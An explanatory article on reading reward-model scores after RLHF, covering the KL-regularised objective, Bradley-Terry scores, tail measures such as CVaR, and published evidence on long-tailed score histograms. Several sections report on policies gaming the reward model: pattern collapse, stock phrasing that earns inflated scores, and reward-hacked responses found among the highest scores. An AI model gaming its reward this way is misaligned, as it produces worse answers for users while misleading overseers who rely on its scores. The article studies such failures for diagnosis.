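# Reading reward-model scores after RLHF: how to find a tail of poor responses that the average hides

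## What a reward-model score is and how RLHF changes it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its responses. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. A second model, the reward model, learns from such choices to score any response with a single number. The language model is then trained to produce responses that score higher.

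Teams that train models with RLHF usually report progress as a rise in the mean reward-model score. The mean can rise while a minority of responses stay poor or get worse. Finding those responses requires some knowledge of what a score measures and what an average leaves out.

### The three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the RLHF recipe that later work treats as standard. OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, a model that continued text, to follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT.

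The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers that contractors wrote to about 13,000 prompts. The result is a policy, which is a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Later training starts from this policy and stays close to it, so it also serves as the reference policy.

In the second stage, the contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward model is a copy of a fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score, instead of predicting the next word. Training pushes the score of the preferred response in each pair above that of the other.

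The third stage needs no human labels. The policy writes responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy. PPO also uses a value model, which estimates the score to expect from each point in a text. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) describes the update as based on the advantage, which is how much better a choice of word turned out than the average choice at that point. PPO makes words with a positive advantage more probable and words with a negative advantage less probable. "Proximal" refers to a limit on how much a single update may change the policy.

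Left to itself, this process would chase the score wherever it led. The objective therefore has two parts:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt, y a response that the policy π writes, r(x, y) its score, and E the average over prompts and responses. The second part is the KL penalty, which is the coefficient β times the KL divergence. To calculate the divergence, each response's probability under the trained policy is divided by its probability under the reference policy, and the logarithms of these ratios are averaged over the trained policy's own responses. If the trained policy is four times as likely as the reference policy to write some response, the logarithm is about 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the penalty for that response is about 0.14 points. "Score" means r alone, before the penalty is subtracted.

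Zheng, Dou and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from converging on one high-scoring way of answering, and it keeps responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as their starting point:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

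Z(x) only rescales the probabilities for a prompt so that they add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with scores of 1 and 0. With β at 0.5, the worse response ends up with 12% of the probability. With β at 0.1, it appears about once in 22,000 attempts. In the ideal case, RLHF shifts the odds between two responses to the same prompt towards the one with the higher score, but never removes the other. The worse response can even remain more common. If the reference policy wrote it 99% of the time, the trained policy with β at 0.5 would still write it about 93% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, and the worst responses affect the objective only through the average. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, argue that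 the average is a fragile target when the scores have a long tail.

Developers have added steps to the recipe since 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) treats RLHF as one component of a longer process. Developers now also run reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and some train a set of specialist models and distil them into one. Learned reward models are still used. For example, the final training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, combines checkable rewards with preference scores.

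### What one point means

The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It gives each competitor a positive strength and sets the probability that A beats B to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength of a response is e raised to the power of its score, a line of algebra turns this into

P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

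Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 point gives about 73%, 2 points 88% and 3 points 95%. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

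A point is meaningful only as a difference between two responses to the same prompt. That difference predicts what people like the original labellers would prefer, and the prediction can be wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the model "a local approximation to a complex feedback process". The 73% figure also doesn't apply to every reward model. Some learn from ratings on a fixed scale instead of pairs, so a point in their scores is a point on that scale.

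### A zero that can move

Suppose two poems written for one prompt score 2 and 1, and two answers to a tax question score −3 and −4. In each pair, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that the first response is preferred. Adding 5 to both tax scores would make them 2 and 1 without changing the gap or the training loss. The same holds for any constant and any prompt, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. Training on pairs therefore gives no direct reason to read the tax answer at −3 as worse than the poem at 1.

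Ouyang and colleagues noted that adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, and before the third stage they shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0. This sets one zero point for the whole model but does not remove constants that differ from prompt to prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy. For a given prompt, that function adds the same constant to every response's score. This multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are divided by Z(x). The difference therefore hardly matters for training the policy, but it matters a good deal when you put scores from many prompts into one histogram and look at the left end, because the constant can vary between prompts.

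In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to score the validation set of HelpSteer2, a public collection of rated responses. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in scores, depending on the model, but about 0% of the variation in human ratings of the same responses. The free constant may not explain all of this, because three of the six models were trained on ratings, and a loss on ratings does penalise scores at the wrong level.

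The level of a prompt's scores also seems to carry some information about quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also used an older collection, HelpSteer, in which human ratings do differ between prompts. There, the models' mean score for a prompt correlated with the mean human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. They then selected the top 30% of responses by score, once using raw scores and once after subtracting from each score the mean for other responses to the same prompt. Subtracting the mean made the selection worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. So the level of a prompt's scores seems to reflect both quality and an arbitrary offset, and you can't tell from the score alone how much comes from each.

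### Words for the shape of a set of scores

Take ten scores, in order: −6, −2, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3.

The mean, which is the sum of the scores divided by how many there are, is 0.6. A quantile is the score at or below which a stated fraction of the scores lies. Two of the ten scores are −2 or lower, so the 20% quantile is −2. The lower tail is the worst-scoring fraction, and the upper tail is the best-scoring fraction. Here the worst 20% are the scores −6 and −2, and the best 20% are the two 3s. Skew is how lopsided the scores are. These have a negative skew because a few are very low. Those low scores reduce the mean to 0.6, while the median, the midpoint of the ordered scores, is 1.5.

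Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance, is the mean of the worst fraction α of the reward scores. With α at 20%, it is the mean of −6 and −2, which is −4. Unlike the quantile, it depends on how bad each of those scores is. If the −6 were a −16, the 20% quantile would stay at −2 but the CVaR would fall to −9.

The worst fraction of the scores may not contain a whole number of responses. For example, the worst 25% of ten scores is two and a half scores. The definition in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) counts only part of the boundary score. With −6, −2 and 0 as the three lowest scores, the average of the worst 25% is (−6 − 2 + 0.5 × 0) / 2.5 = −3.2.

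First-order stochastic dominance compares two whole sets of scores. One set dominates another if, at every threshold, its share of scores below the threshold is no larger than the other set's. Adding 1 to all ten scores produces a set that dominates the original. If training instead raises the six best scores by 2 points each and lowers the worst from −6 to −7, the mean rises from 0.6 to 1.7. But the new set does not dominate the original, because one score in ten now lies below −6.5 and none did before.

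Dominance is a demanding standard. As *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, one set of scores dominates another exactly when the first has at least as high an average under every way of valuing scores that never ranks a lower score above a higher one. The dominating set's mean, every quantile and every CVaR are therefore at least as high as the other set's. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) applies this family of comparisons to language models.

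The set of scores after training can dominate the set before it even if some prompts score lower than they did. For example, if two prompts score 0 and 2 before training and 3 and 0 after it, the later set dominates the earlier one, although the second prompt has lost 2 points.

### Three distributions that look alike

"The distribution of scores" can refer to several things. Suppose a policy writes three responses to each of three prompts:

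| Prompt | Scores of its three responses | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4, 4, −5 | 1 |
| Q | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| R | −2, −2, −2 | −2 |

One distribution contains the scores of all responses to a single prompt. Prompt P has a bad response tail because the policy can answer it well but sometimes fails. Another distribution contains the mean score of each prompt. Here P looks as good as Q, and only R is in the prompt tail. A histogram of all nine scores mixes the two distributions. Its worst third is −5, −2 and −2, where the −5 is an occasional failure on P and the two −2s come from R, which the policy consistently answers poorly. With only one response per prompt, nobody could tell these two problems apart, because a single −5 could come from either kind of prompt.

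The free constant affects the two distributions differently. Adding 6 to every score of prompt R moves R from the bottom of the table to the top, even though its responses and the preferences that the reward model predicts stay the same. No constant can hide the failure in P, because it would shift all of P's scores equally and leave the 9-point gap between its best and worst responses unchanged.

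Sampling more responses will not show how much readers disagree about any one of them. An ordinary reward model gives a terse answer one number, even if half of its readers like it and the other half find it rude. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two responses' scores is 0 both when readers have strong but evenly split preferences and when they have no preference. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of a broader probabilistic framework, under particular assumptions about the distributions involved.

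Disagreement of this kind is common. The labellers whose rankings trained InstructGPT's reward model agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, a rate Ouyang and colleagues considered high. The similar figure of 73% for a one-point gap is the share of labellers expected to favour the higher-scoring response, not the rate at which two labellers agree. If every pair of responses split labellers to the same degree, two labellers would agree 72.6% of the time when about 84% of all labellers favoured the same response, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.6 points.

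## What has been observed in score histograms after training

The claim that RLHF leaves a long tail rests mainly on two histograms from 2023. Both came from overlapping teams at Fudan University and ByteDance with the same lead author, so the second is not an independent check on the first. A distribution has a long tail when a small share of its scores lies far from the rest. The tail can be at the low end, the high end or both, and a few very low scores point to different faults than a few very high ones.

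### A tail that appeared when training collapsed

Zheng, Dou and colleagues published the earlier histogram in July 2023, in an appendix to their study of PPO. Most of their PPO experiments used a Chinese-language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 queries that called for a helpful answer and 8,000 that tested whether the model would avoid a harmful one. At different points in training, they scored responses to validation prompts with the same format and source as the training prompts.

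The researchers report that the distribution of scores stayed "identical" while training was stable. They probably mean that it kept its shape, since a truly identical distribution would rule out any rise in the mean. The distribution became long-tailed after what they call pattern collapse, in which the policy falls back on particular ways of writing that earn unusually high scores. The collapsed policy's responses were consistently longer and more predictable. Higher scores no longer meant better behaviour, as judged by human evaluators and GPT-4.

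They attribute this to prompts having different ceilings on the reward that PPO can reach, and conclude that the best policy should appear some time before the collapse. They don't say how ceilings would produce a tail, but a made-up example shows one way. Suppose 100 prompts all start with scores near 0, and PPO raises them together. Ninety can reach 4, while the other ten can't get past 1. Until the scores reach 1, the histogram moves to the right without changing shape. After that, the ten stay at 1 while the rest rise to 4, so the ten form a lower tail 3 points below the rest, although none of their scores fell.

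Different ceilings could just as well produce an upper tail. Suppose scores level off at 1 on ninety prompts, and on the other ten the policy learns to use a stock phrase that the reward model overrates, which raises their scores to 4. The suspect responses then have the highest scores.

Zheng, Dou and colleagues do not state in the caption which end of their histogram has the tail. Their main text mentions the long tail shortly after describing a policy that gets abnormally high scores by cheating, which weakly suggests the upper end. Anyone who cites this histogram as evidence of a *lower* tail is adding a claim that is not in the text.

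The two passages also differ on timing. In the appendix, the distribution holds steady and changes only after the collapse, whereas in the main text the scores "gradually deviate" from their original distribution. A lengthening tail might give early warning of a collapse if the change is gradual, but not if it appears only after the run has failed. For monitoring, the paper instead recommends the KL divergence from the supervised model and the length and perplexity of responses, where perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model.

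A strength of this histogram is that it follows a single set of prompts through training. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores stays the same as long as the reward model does, so the change in shape must come from changes in the responses.

This evidence is limited by the kind of run it came from. The main text links the long tail to "vanilla" PPO, the plain version of the algorithm. Zheng, Dou and colleagues compared ways of restraining the policy, and only a penalty on KL divergence and a term that rewards varied output kept training stable for long. The standard recipe includes the KL penalty. A collapsed policy is also a poor example of a problem hidden by a good average, because its faults are not confined to a minority of responses. Human evaluators could see that the run had gone wrong without looking at a tail.

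The paper also doesn't show any responses from the tail, and some of the lowest scores in a histogram could belong to responses that honestly admit a lack of information. In the English test data, the authors noticed that their reward model tended to mark down such responses. In one example, a user asks for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish. One response asks for more details, and the other confidently but wrongly describes kleicha as a porridge. The human label favours the first response, but the reward model gave the second a higher score.

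### A histogram of the training prompts

The second histogram, published by Zheng, Shen and colleagues in October 2023, is closer to the usual claim. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to compare PPO with their own method, which trains harder on prompts that lag behind. After training, they plotted both policies' reward scores on the training dataset. They describe PPO's scores as long-tailed and their own method's as close to a Gaussian (a symmetrical bell curve). From this they infer that their method does not overfit to outliers or shortcuts in the training data.

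They report no histogram for the supervised model from which both policies started, so it is unclear whether PPO turned bell-shaped scores into long-tailed ones or failed to remove a tail that was already there. Only the first would mean that RLHF made the distribution worse.

It is also unclear which version of PPO the histogram shows. Its label is just "PPO", but the paper's list of baselines has separate entries for "PPO" and "PPO w/ KL". Going by that list, the label means PPO without a KL penalty, a version that the paper reports became unstable on the Anthropic dialogue data and tended to produce meaningless text. Yet the appendix on training details gives a KL coefficient of 0.05 for PPO in general, which would mean that the plotted policy did have a penalty.

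Their training curves for the same dialogue data suggest, but don't prove, that training went wrong. PPO's return, the total reward the algorithm tries to raise, grew at first and then declined. If the histogram comes from that run, it may show a policy that had already started to get worse. The tail would then be another example of what the first paper reported after collapse, and would reveal little about a well-regulated run.

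Even if the comparison is fair, a bell shape does not guarantee fewer low scores. For example, two hypothetical policies could each have a mean score of 1.8. The first policy's scores cluster tightly around 2, except for an obvious lower tail of 5% at −2. The second policy's scores follow a perfect bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. This looks healthier, but about 8% of the second policy's scores fall below −1, against 5% of the first's. The first policy is still worse by some other measures, so the answer depends on where the threshold lies. Zheng, Shen and colleagues give no threshold, quantile or measure of skew for either of the policies they compare.

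The paper also does not specify which side of the histogram PPO's tail is on. Its discussion of outliers and shortcut patterns would fit an upper tail of inflated scores, but its motivation, that reinforcement learning neglects difficult examples, would fit a lower tail. The paper does not quote or rate any responses from the tail, so it gives no evidence linking a response's position in the histogram to its quality.

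The choice of prompts also limits the result. PPO had optimised the policy on these prompts, and the tail may be longer or shorter on prompts that users send later. The paper also tests new kinds of prompts, but it reports those results as win rates (the share of comparisons that one policy wins), not as score distributions. Training also normalised the scores and clipped them at 5, and the paper does not specify whether the plotted scores are from before or after this step. Clipping would move any more extreme scores to the edge of the plot and make a tail look shorter than it was.

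Zheng, Shen and colleagues cite three earlier papers, one of them their own group's study from July, for the statement that reinforcement learning concentrates on easy, high-reward data. They also question how reliable RLHF is in unseen situations and in the worst case, citing *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a July 2023 survey by Casper, Davies and colleagues. Their doubt is a reason to treat the effect of RLHF on worst-case behaviour as unknown, but neither it nor a histogram of uncertain origin shows that bad responses became more common.

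### What later papers publish

Score distributions from before and after RLHF are hard to find for current models. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) is the nearest recent example, but it studies OPT-350M, a small, old model with 350 million parameters that Meta released in 2022. It contains box plots of reward scores for the base model and for versions trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO), and both. DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without using a separate reward model during training.

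The base model had the lowest median scores and the widest spread, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Supervised fine-tuning, with or without DPO afterward, raised the medians and narrowed the spread. DPO alone also improved on the base model but left more variation than supervised fine-tuning did.

This is weak evidence against a long tail after RLHF. None of the four versions went through PPO, and most of the contrast is with a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Box plots can also hide changes in the tail. The box covers the middle half of the scores, so it would not move if the worst 5% fell by another 3 points. The change could appear only in the whiskers or in the separate dots that some box plots use for outliers.

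Reports on larger models tend to track averages. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) documents Amazon's eight-stage training recipe for a 106-billion-parameter model, with the stated aim of letting other teams reproduce it. For RLHF, the last stage, it plots the training reward at each step, the reward-model score on a separate set of prompts at every fifth step, and the mean response length. It also reports that the win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of demanding user requests, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing.

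These are substantial gains, but the section on RLHF contains no distribution of scores. A win rate could rise by 6 points because the policy newly wins on 6% of prompts and keeps all its earlier wins, or because it newly wins on 10% and now loses on 4% that it used to win. Chang and colleagues warn that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

Their preparatory work contains a useful caution for anyone who plots such a histogram. Before choosing prompts for the RLHF stage, they used one reward model to score existing pairs of responses from three public collections:

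| Collection | Mean score of preferred responses | Mean score of rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 |

In a single histogram of all three collections, the responses that people *preferred* in HH-RLHF would score about 16 points lower than those that people *rejected* in Arena Human Preference. If HH-RLHF supplied only a small share of the prompts, its responses would look like a long lower tail. A long tail in a single snapshot may therefore reflect the mixture of prompts as much as the effects of training. Chang and colleagues advise against using the scores to rank the three collections, because the scores have no common zero.

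Some recent work focuses on the shape of the distribution, but it concerns policies trained specifically to avoid bad outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) optimises the CVaR of the rewards. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the trained policy's whole distribution of costs (harmfulness scores) with the reference policy's, by sampling responses from each and calculating the quantiles of their costs. A team running ordinary RLHF could make the same comparison with its reward scores, since it already has both policies and the reward model.

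The clearest link between a score distribution and the responses behind it concerns the upper end. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that newly collected prompts did not improve RLHF results. To find out why, the researchers plotted the reward scores for these prompts on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the model's output is on a par with a reference response. They then read the outputs that scored above 0.5. A substantial portion showed reward hacking and were worse than the best responses selected earlier. The hacking was more frequent and severe at higher scores.

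This was a single snapshot, so it does not show how the distribution changed during training. But the researchers read the responses, which neither 2023 paper reports doing for its tail. The poor responses they found had high scores, so searching only the lower tail would have missed them.

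## How the mean can rise while some responses stay poor or get worse

Low scores after training can have several causes. Scores may have risen less on some prompts than on others, or fallen on some while rising on the rest. Or a few very high scores may have raised the mean while most responses stayed the same. Knowing how RLHF would change the scores if training worked perfectly helps to tell these cases apart.

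### What perfect training does to the scores

The exact solution that Rafailov and colleagues start from, π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x), takes only a few lines to prove. Call this ideal policy π*. Taking logarithms of its formula and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Now substitute the right-hand side for the score in the objective of any policy π on prompt x. The reference policy cancels, which leaves

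E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the unique best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this proof, and *EXACT* (2026) reaches the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. The first paper adds that the full objective is an average of separate problems, one for each prompt. The ideal policy therefore never gives up reward on one prompt to gain it on another.

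The ideal policy also can't make the lower tail worse. It multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β)/Z(x), which increases with the score r. This factor equals 1 at a score of β · log Z(x), so responses below that pivot become rarer and responses above it become more common. For any threshold below the pivot, the share of scores under the threshold falls because every response there becomes rarer. For any threshold above the pivot, that share also falls, because every response over the threshold becomes more common. The new scores therefore first-order stochastically dominate the old ones, meaning every quantile is at least as high as before.

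The result also holds for a histogram that pools scores from many prompts. The share of all scores below a threshold is the average of the individual prompts' shares. None of those shares has risen, so the average hasn't either. Arbitrary constants in each prompt's scores don't affect this, as long as the reward model and the mix of prompts stay the same.

The argument also holds without the KL penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that as β approaches zero, the ideal policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference policy could write at all.

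Dominance, however, holds only for the score that training maximised. If that score was the sum of a helpfulness reward and a safety reward, helpfulness alone could fall. Dominance also doesn't guarantee better responses. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives a formula for the ideal policy's odds between two outputs and notes that optimisation makes the worse output more likely when the reward model ranks it higher. Quality can then fall even as every quantile of the scores rises.

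### Unequal gains

A prompt's mean score rises more when its scores vary more widely under the reference policy. Suppose those scores follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. Multiplying that curve by exp(r/β) and rescaling gives another bell curve of the same width, with its mean at m + s²/β. Because the gain is proportional to s², a prompt with a third of the standard deviation gains only a ninth as much.

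Suppose β is 0.25 and every prompt starts with a mean score of 0. The scores have a standard deviation of 1 on 90% of the prompts and 0.3 on the other 10%. The mean score rises by 1/0.25, or 4 points, on the first group and by 0.09/0.25, or 0.36 points, on the second.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, wide prompts | 0 | 4 |
| Mean, narrow prompts | 0 | 0.36 |
| Mean, all scores | 0 | 3.64 |
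| Median, all scores | 0 | 3.86 |
| 5% quantile, all scores | −1.59 | 0.36 |
| Skew, all scores | 0 | −0.85 |

RLHF raised the score on every prompt, so every quantile rose. But it raised some scores far more than others, so the histogram now has a clear tail on the left, and the distance from the median down to the 5% quantile has grown from 1.59 points to 3.50. Someone who saw only the "after" histogram might wrongly conclude that RLHF had damaged a minority of responses.

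The tail also came from a different group of prompts after training. Before training, almost all of the worst 5% of scores came from wide prompts, where the policy sometimes wrote an unusually bad answer. Afterwards, more than 99% came from narrow prompts. Comparing the two tails response by response would therefore compare answers to different prompts.

Whether the new tail is a problem depends on why the scores for those prompts fell in a narrow range. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", most answers are correct and equally good, so there was little to gain. Scores also fall in a narrow range when the policy's answers to a hard legal question are all equally wrong, or when the answers differ in quality but the reward model can't tell them apart. The scores alone can't distinguish these cases, because the overall level of a prompt's scores is partly arbitrary.

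Real scores don't follow perfect bell curves. The derivatives in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) lead to a more general rule: as the KL penalty weakens, the mean score on a prompt rises with 1/β at a rate equal to the current variance of the scores. On a bell curve the variance stays constant, so the mean keeps rising. A real policy eventually runs out of better responses, so its scores cluster near the best one available, the variance shrinks, and the mean stops rising. This is one possible source of the ceilings that Zheng and colleagues proposed as the cause of their long tail.

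The variance at the start can also be a bad guide to what the ideal policy would achieve. Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly once in 10,000 attempts, and that a correct answer scores 3 and a wrong one 0. The variance is about 0.0009, so with β at 0.25 the bell-curve formula predicts a gain of 0.004 points. The exact formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹², or about 163,000, so the ideal policy answers correctly 94% of the time, with a mean score of 2.83.

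Training would probably never teach the model to answer this prompt correctly. With eight responses sampled per visit to the prompt, fewer than one visit in a thousand would produce a correct answer. On the other visits, all eight responses score 0, so there is nothing to reinforce.

The gradient for a prompt is the direction and size of the change in the model's parameters that would raise the prompt's expected reward. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the gradient's size is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. When the policy's responses all score about the same, the gradient is therefore close to zero, whether they are all excellent or all terrible. The same holds for PPO. The Adam optimiser doesn't fix this, because it rescales the update for the whole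 batch, and these prompts still contribute almost nothing to that update.

They then looked for such prompts in GRUE, a collection of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the seven datasets contained many prompts with poor rewards that barely varied. Reinforcement learning did little to improve the responses to these prompts, while supervised fine-tuning did improve them. Raising the learning rate, raising the sampling temperature and adding a bonus for varied output all failed to solve the problem. A first stage of supervised fine-tuning helped. On some datasets, fine-tuning on only 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward that it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

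These are small models from 2019, and GRUE's rewards include measures such as overlap with a reference text. The standard RLHF recipe also begins with supervised fine-tuning, so it should have less of this problem than reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. Still, this is the most direct evidence that responses to a group of prompts can stay poor while the average improves.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the same question for RLHF in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's responses to one prompt. Their main theorem gives a minimum time for the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount. This minimum scales as the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the average variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time.

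To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against several reward models, all normalised to the same scale. A separate high-quality reward model served as the true reward. Over the first epoch (one pass through the prompts), the variance a reward model produced correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the score used for training and at 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. One reward model ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them all similar scores. Its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the ordinary, less accurate ones, and the policy trained on it improved much more slowly.

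That experiment compares reward models, and the theorem averages the variance over all training prompts. Neither identifies a lagging group of prompts within one run, so the claim about individual prompts relies on the 2023 theorem and the GRUE results. The later paper does give a reason why slow prompts may stay slow. Developers usually run policy-gradient training for only a few epochs because the true reward can start to fall if they continue, so the run ends when the fast prompts have gained what they safely can.

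### Losses that the average absorbs

The previous example produced a tail without any prompt getting worse. In the next one, a group of prompts really does get worse. Take 1,000 prompts and one mean score for each:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 950 prompts | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 50 prompts | 0.5 | −4.0 |
| Mean of all 1,000 | 0.975 | 1.32 |

The mean rises by about a third of a point, and the win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained policy scores higher, is 95%. But the mean of the worst 5% drops from 0.5 to −4.0. According to the Bradley-Terry formula, readers would prefer the new response on those 50 prompts only about 1% of the time.

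The mean can rise despite much larger losses than this. The 950 improved prompts add 0.57 points to the overall mean, so each of the other 50 could lose 11.4 points before the mean fell. A win rate is even less sensitive to the size of losses, because a loss of 11 points counts the same as a loss of 0.1.

A policy that maximized its training objective would not produce these numbers, because it could have copied the reference policy on the 50 prompts. That would have kept their mean at 0.5 with no KL penalty, and the overall mean would have been 1.545. So if a quantile falls under the same reward model used in training, and the fall is too large to be sampling noise, the policy is not at the optimum of its objective. This can happen for several reasons.

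The easiest explanation to rule out is a difference in how you sampled the responses. In the earlier example, the reference policy writes the worse of two responses to a prompt 99% of the time, and the ideal trained policy writes it 93% of the time. If you sample the reference policy normally but always take the trained policy's most probable response, you get the worse response from the trained policy every time, so training appears to have hurt even though it helped.

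Another possible cause is that training stopped early. An unfinished run may not have moved the policy straight toward the ideal one, so some quantiles of its scores may be no higher than before. Suppose the policy has three responses to a prompt: a dull one that it writes 70% of the time, which scores 0; a good one that it writes 29% of the time, which scores 2; and a bad one that it writes 1% of the time, which scores −1. The mean is 0.57.

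In the simplest model of training, each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that logit. A gradient step changes each logit by the response's probability times its score minus the mean score. With a step size of 1, the dull response's logit falls by 0.40 and the good one's rises by 0.41. The bad one's falls by only 0.016, because its probability is so low. Rescaled to add up to 1, the new probabilities are 51% for the dull response, 48% for the good one and 1.07% for the bad one.

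The mean has risen from 0.57 to 0.95, but the bad response has also become slightly more likely. The dull response became less likely, and part of the probability it lost went to the bad response. The KL penalty has no effect on this first step because the policy still equals the reference policy. At the optimum with β = 0.25, the bad response would have almost no probability.

A language model answers all prompts with the same parameters rather than having a separate logit for every response, so a change that helps on one prompt can hurt on another. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when the policy must come from a limited family, maximising the objective selects the member with the smallest KL( π ‖ π* ). Over many prompts, the selected policy minimises the average of these divergences. If no available policy is close to the ideal on all of 1,000 prompts, the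 best compromise may well be one that fits 950 of them closely and the other 50 poorly. This can happen even when the training algorithm works correctly, because the objective averages over prompts.

There is evidence of such interference in reinforcement learning on language models. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) studied training on problems with checkable answers. Average accuracy on a single attempt tended to rise, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell when averaged over four benchmarks. The researchers attributed this to "negative interference". As the model learned to solve some problems, it became less likely to solve others that the base model had got right, and this effect grew as training continued. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), training models on mathematics after chat caused a sharp drop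 in chat performance.

Neither study reports reward-model scores from a single ordinary RLHF run, so they show that the mechanism exists but not how often it creates a lower tail. The drop in chat performance also has a simpler partial explanation. The mathematics stage included no chat prompts, so its objective did not penalize worse chat responses. The same applies to any prompt missing from the training set, because training rewards the policy only on the prompts in that set, even though the ideal policy is defined for every prompt.

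The last possible explanation is the pattern collapse that Zheng and colleagues described. A stock phrasing that scores high on most prompts could score very low on a few, but the researchers don't report which prompts got lower scores.

For some prompts, you can estimate how far a trained policy is from the ideal one without doing any more training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the ideal policy by sampling 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy and weighting each by the exponential of its scaled score. The researchers did this to check that their results held for more than one way of optimising a reward. The same weights would also give you the score quantiles that perfect training should reach, which you could compare with those of your trained policy.

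The estimate works only while the ideal policy stays fairly close to the reference policy. For the wide prompts in the earlier example, the ideal mean is 4 standard deviations above the reference mean. Only about one reference response in 32,000 scores that high, so a pool of 8,192 would usually contain none. For the narrow prompts, the ideal mean is 1.2 standard deviations above the reference mean, so a pool of that size is ample.

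### A few extreme scores

The mean can also rise because a tiny share of responses receive huge scores while the rest stay the same. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that under some conditions the KL penalty does not prevent this.

A reward model's score can be written as the response's true quality plus an error. The important property of the error is how quickly large values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

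They prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target mean, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy reaches the target within that divergence. The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a very high threshold t, raising the total probability of all responses scoring above it to c/t, where c is a constant, and reducing the other probabilities in proportion. The responses above t have total probability c/t, so they add at least about c to the mean. As t grows, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

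For example, suppose the probability that a score exceeds t is 1/t³ for any t above 1, and let c be 10.

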